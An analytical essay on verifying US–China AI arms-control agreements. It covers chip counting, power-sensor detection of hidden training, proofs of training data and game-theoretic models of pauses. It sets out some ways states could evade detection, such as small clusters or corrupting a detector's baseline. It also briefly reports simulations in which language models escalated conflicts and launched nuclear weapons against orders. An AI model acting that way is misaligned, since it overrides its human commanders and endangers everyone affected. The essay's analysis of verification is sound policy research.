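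Punishing a violation is harder too. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state reveals a new weapon immediately to bargain from strength. Under that assumption, a cheater loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ) in each period, where λ is the chance that its arming succeeds and τ is the chance of detection if it has not yet succeeded. But a state with a secretly trained intelligence model has good reason to hide it, since a rival that knew about it could deploy decoys or plant false reports. If success stayed hidden, the probability would fall to τ. With λ at 0.9 and τ at 0.1, it would drop from 91 to 10 percent.

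### Finding the chips

An agreement based on hardware would start with each state listing its data centres and AI chips. Inspectors would count the chips, check how they were being used, and look for any the state had left off its list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into chips, taps on the traffic between chips, power sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They expect states could get round the first three until researchers make much more progress. The other three need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

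Inspectors can easily count the chips in a building they are allowed to enter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes too much labour to be continuous.

Undeclared buildings are the bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100-equivalent chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a hotel. At 100 chips, the installation fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

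Sales records help locate AI chips, but they leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owning company but matched only 15 percent of the total to particular large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work, enough for a thousand clusters of a thousand chips each. New chips are easier to follow because very few factories make them, but tracking them would not locate the ones already sold.

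All this comes from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the tests used ordinary data centres that nobody had tried to conceal, and a state trying to hide a site could make it harder to detect.

### Four hours on a thousand chips

Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens therefore takes

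6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations.

A secret archive of ten billion tokens would be large, roughly 15 million pages. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's nominal peak, would need about 174 days to train a model on it. A thousand such chips would finish in a little over four hours.

Pretraining a leading model takes far more computation. The leading American companies rarely publish figures for their newest models, but the same formula gives an idea of the scale. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 80,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run. A hundred thousand chips would need about 139 days. Satellite images and power records could reveal a site of that size long before the training ended.

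Most proposed agreements are meant to cover runs of the second kind. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with numerical thresholds. The lowest threshold for monitoring based on total computing is 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning run falls below it.

One of the four proposals would also monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s, which would cover the thousand chips. But a state could use 15. Those would not have enough memory to retrain the whole model, which usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, but they could train a small set of extra weights in 12 days or less. A rule that covered 15 chips would also cover many university laboratories and small companies.

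Short runs are also easy for visiting inspectors to miss. Inspectors who spent one randomly chosen day a month in a building would have about a 4 percent chance of being there during any part of a four-hour run. If a state retrained its model every month, they would have a 38 percent chance of being present for at least one run in a year, but they would still have to recognise what the chips were doing.

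### Watching what the chips do

Sensors can monitor chips continuously. Training and inference load a chip differently, so its power use gives some indication of which it is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that inspectors get temporary access to the code, record how the chips behave during approved work, and later look for departures from that record. They warn that earlier successes at recognising workloads did not involve an operator trying to hide anything. A state might slow its training to make it look like inference. If this doubled the time, the run on a thousand chips would take about eight hours instead of four.

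Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea against deliberate evasion. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector only to the declared work (inference and idling), with no examples of training. He then hid 188 short bursts of training among declared inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

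This is the most encouraging result for verifying a ban on classified-data training. If a state declared that a secure data centre only runs finished models, a sensor outside the chips could check that claim without reading any files. The sensor would work much like the one at the missile factory.

Power use would still show the inspector how busy the chips are, and a sudden surge at an intelligence agency could warn a rival that an operation was coming. The rule would also have to forbid all training in the building, including training on public text, because the sensor cannot detect which data the chips are using. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing set the detector off almost continuously.

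Cheating is easiest while inspectors are recording the approved work. Kimpson showed that 18 five-second stretches of training, 90 seconds in total, could ruin the recording used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed the best-disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording and regularly test the detector with training they had hidden themselves.

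His model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip. If every chip in a thousand-chip cluster raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would get about 2,700 a day, although they could ignore alarms that only a few chips raised. He also did not test a disguised form of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Detection of the disguised form fell to 43 percent in one earlier experiment. In another it fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but adding a second test brought it back to at least 98 percent. Low-rank adaptation is a common way to fine-tune a large model and takes little compute, so a state training on classified data could well choose it.

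Inspectors could instead watch the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Under the scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), they would record the time and a hash of everything that passed through. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the data changes, but it does not reveal the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. For a secret facility, inspectors would also have to guard the doors, because an officer could carry 140 gigabytes of weights out on a drive.

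### Proving what a model was trained on

Chip counts and sensors don't show which data went into a model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, called a proof of training data. The developer gives the inspector the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The inspector then checks whether those data could have produced those weights.

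One test uses the fact that a model briefly does better on passages it has just seen. If L(w; x) is again the model's error in predicting passage x, the inspector calculates

M(x) = average L(w; v) − L(w; x)

where the v's are passages that the developer kept out of training. M should jump at the checkpoint just after the model trained on x, then fade. If the developer invented a checkpoint or claimed to have used data that it did not, the jump will be missing.

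A second safeguard stops the developer from inventing a false training history afterwards. The developer must calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would change the order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. Inspectors can also repeat part of the training and compare the results. The new tests, which sampled 1 percent of the data, added about 1.3 percent to the cost of training.

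Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on a small model with 124 million parameters. They caught several kinds of forgery, but the method is weakest against the kind that matters most here, where a developer reports all the public data and secretly adds something else. The memorisation test cannot find passages the inspector does not have. Repeating the right part of the training would expose the addition, but their run had 18 parts. If only one part contained secret files, an inspector who repeated two at random would have an 11 percent chance of picking it. A large addition would also make the weights change suspiciously fast, but a modest one could go unnoticed.

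The method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. It also requires the developer to show the inspector everything. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work, but suggested that a secure computer trusted by both sides could provide it.

Later researchers have worked on both accuracy and secrecy. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, as *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, so an honest rerun may not match the original. *SciCheck* (2026) does not require whole training runs to match and instead repeats short stretches, where the differences are small. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the differences by fixing the order of every operation, so that many auditors with ordinary hardware can each replay a few steps exactly. It relies on published data,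 so an intelligence agency could not use it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines quick checks of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters. An inspector can ask whether a particular item was in the training data and get an exact answer, but has to know which item to ask about. The United States could not name a Chinese report it had never seen, and if it named one it had stolen, China would learn of the theft.

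Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to resolving the conflict between transparency and security. They let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses them to tie a language model to an authorised dataset without disclosing the data or the weights, and reduces computation by not proving every training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to make them efficient enough for large language models. Someone would still have to certify that the authorised dataset contained no secrets, and neither government would readily let the other do so.

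Even a perfect proof covers only the model that a state chooses to show. The state could train a model on public text, truthfully prove that it had done so, then copy the weights to another building and fine-tune the copy on secret reports. The proof for the first model would remain valid, and inspectors would again have to look for the chips used for fine-tuning, which might number a thousand or only fifteen.

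### How growth in computing power shortens the time to respond

Limits on large training runs are easier to check, but they may become harder to check over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause advanced AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Neither country improves its models during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months.

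If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. This is longer than its original lag because it gets most of its early progress from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower honors the pause for a year before cheating, it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years only 5.74. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed, but the leader would have less time to notice and respond.

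Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it races without a response, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Monitoring of intensity m detects a cheater within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes development, since 1 is better than 0.6, and both end up with 1. Cheating does not pay as long as

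m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / w = 0.383 / w.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the agreement can no longer last.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement. If both countries also committed to the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement could last 25.5 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. This is discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China if the gap between their models keeps closing.

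Detection does not have to be nearly certain to deter cheating. At the start of Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough. By that standard, even the monthly visits described earlier might have some effect, if inspectors could recognise a training run.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Mutual racing also remains a possible outcome throughout. The monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe, which may be much larger for a model trained on intelligence reports.

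The shrinking response time matters less for classified-data training. More chips could cut a four-hour run to two hours, but people would still need months to find, clean and label the files. The temptation to cheat is probably smaller too. Under Gan's formula, the required response time would be only 1.2 months if the payoff from unanswered cheating were 2.6 instead of 3.2. But mutual restraint would probably be worth less as well, so the two states would pay less for monitoring. If the gains from restraint and from cheating were both half as large, the required time would double to 2.3 months. Hidden chips would remain the main difficulty, and they are a problem from the first day.

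### The case for AI researchers taking the lead

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that diplomats cannot solve such problems without technical help. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They want AI researchers to help define dangerous military capabilities, build tools to detect them, and work out which weights, code, training data and logs states could share without revealing too much.

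Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Any trained expert could check the measurement. No comparable test can show whether a model will recommend a disastrous escalation. They cite simulations in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably and sometimes launched nuclear weapons against orders.

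One proposal is to limit the computing power used for military AI while leaving civilian AI alone, which would avoid many objections from companies. Computing power may also track danger more closely in military systems than in general ones, but this hypothesis needs testing. Fine-tuning is a serious problem for such a limit, because a military can adapt a powerful commercial model with very little computing power of its own.

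Fujimoto and Benz fairly present the case against their own position. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system after decades of talks, because many governments and companies do the research, the necessary skills have spread, and most of the work also has peaceful uses. They think military AI will probably be even harder to verify. They also accept that it may be too early for formal arms control and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

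Their argument is strongest where engineering can make inspection less intrusive, as the neutron measurements did. Kimpson's probe is a small example of such engineering. Researchers can do much less about a government that wants to hide what its intelligence agencies are doing.

### Comparing possible limits

Governments could agree on several kinds of limit, and these differ greatly in how far a rival could check them:

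| Limit | What inspectors would need to know | What they could check in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on classified-data training | Whether any chips, declared or hidden, have trained a model on secrets | Very little, apart from trials of sensors at declared sites |
| Cap on large training runs | Whether any site has used thousands of chips for months | The most, because large sites are hard to hide |
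| Human control of nuclear launches | What software advises commanders, and whether they can overrule it | Almost nothing |
| Shared test standards | Whether each side tests the models it actually uses | The tests themselves, but not the results for secret models |
| Notice of incidents | Whether each side reports what it knows | Only incidents that are visible from outside |

The cap is the easiest to check but would not stop anyone from fine-tuning an existing model. It could still slow military AI indirectly by holding back the commercial models that armed forces adapt. A cap would also restrict civilian companies, so both governments would give up a lot for a modest effect on military models.

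A limit on nuclear command addresses a much greater danger but would be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the systems a state would use to launch its weapons, and a rival could use what the inspectors learned to disable those systems. China and the United States made their 2024 statement on nuclear control without any inspections.

Shared tests and incident notices require the least access. Two laboratories could run the same public test for invented facts and compare methods without exchanging models. A government could stay silent about an accident, but it would gain little if the other side had already seen its effects and was deciding how to respond.

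A narrower ban might also be possible. The two states could each name a few secure data centres and promise to run only finished models there, with power sensors to check compliance. This would not prevent training on classified data at other sites, but it would give both sides experience with the equipment, and a violation at a named site would be a useful warning.

### Promises that nobody can check

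Critics of arms control object that unverifiable promises favour the less open state. Congress, the courts and the press can expose an American programme far more easily than anyone can expose a Chinese or Russian one, so the United States would find it harder to cheat. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials had the same worry about the Soviet Union and therefore pressed for inspections, which Soviet officials resisted.

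An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, adds that Washington tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the negotiations. The Soviet Union, for example, exploited a treaty without inspections to run a biological weapons programme. The United States did leave the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian violation, but only five years after first publicly accusing Russia.

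This is a strong objection to a ban on classified-data training, but it does not apply equally to every limit, because some restraint is worthwhile whatever the other side does. Suppose that keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is worth 4 to a state if its rival does the same and 2 if the rival does not, while handing the decision to software is worth 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. The state should keep people in charge in either case. A Chinese violation would make the world more dangerous, but the United States would not become safer by copying it. Testing a model for invented facts before using it to choose targets is also worthwhile whether or not a rival does it.

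An agreement on such measures may change little, since each state already has reason to adopt them. But even if neither side can detect violations, it can help officials defend testing against colleagues who want to move faster, and it gives the two militaries agreed terms for discussing an accident.

The case for restraint in classified-data training is less clear. Restraint makes sense regardless of what China does only if the risks of theft and planted reports outweigh the added accuracy, and nobody outside the government can yet tell whether they do.
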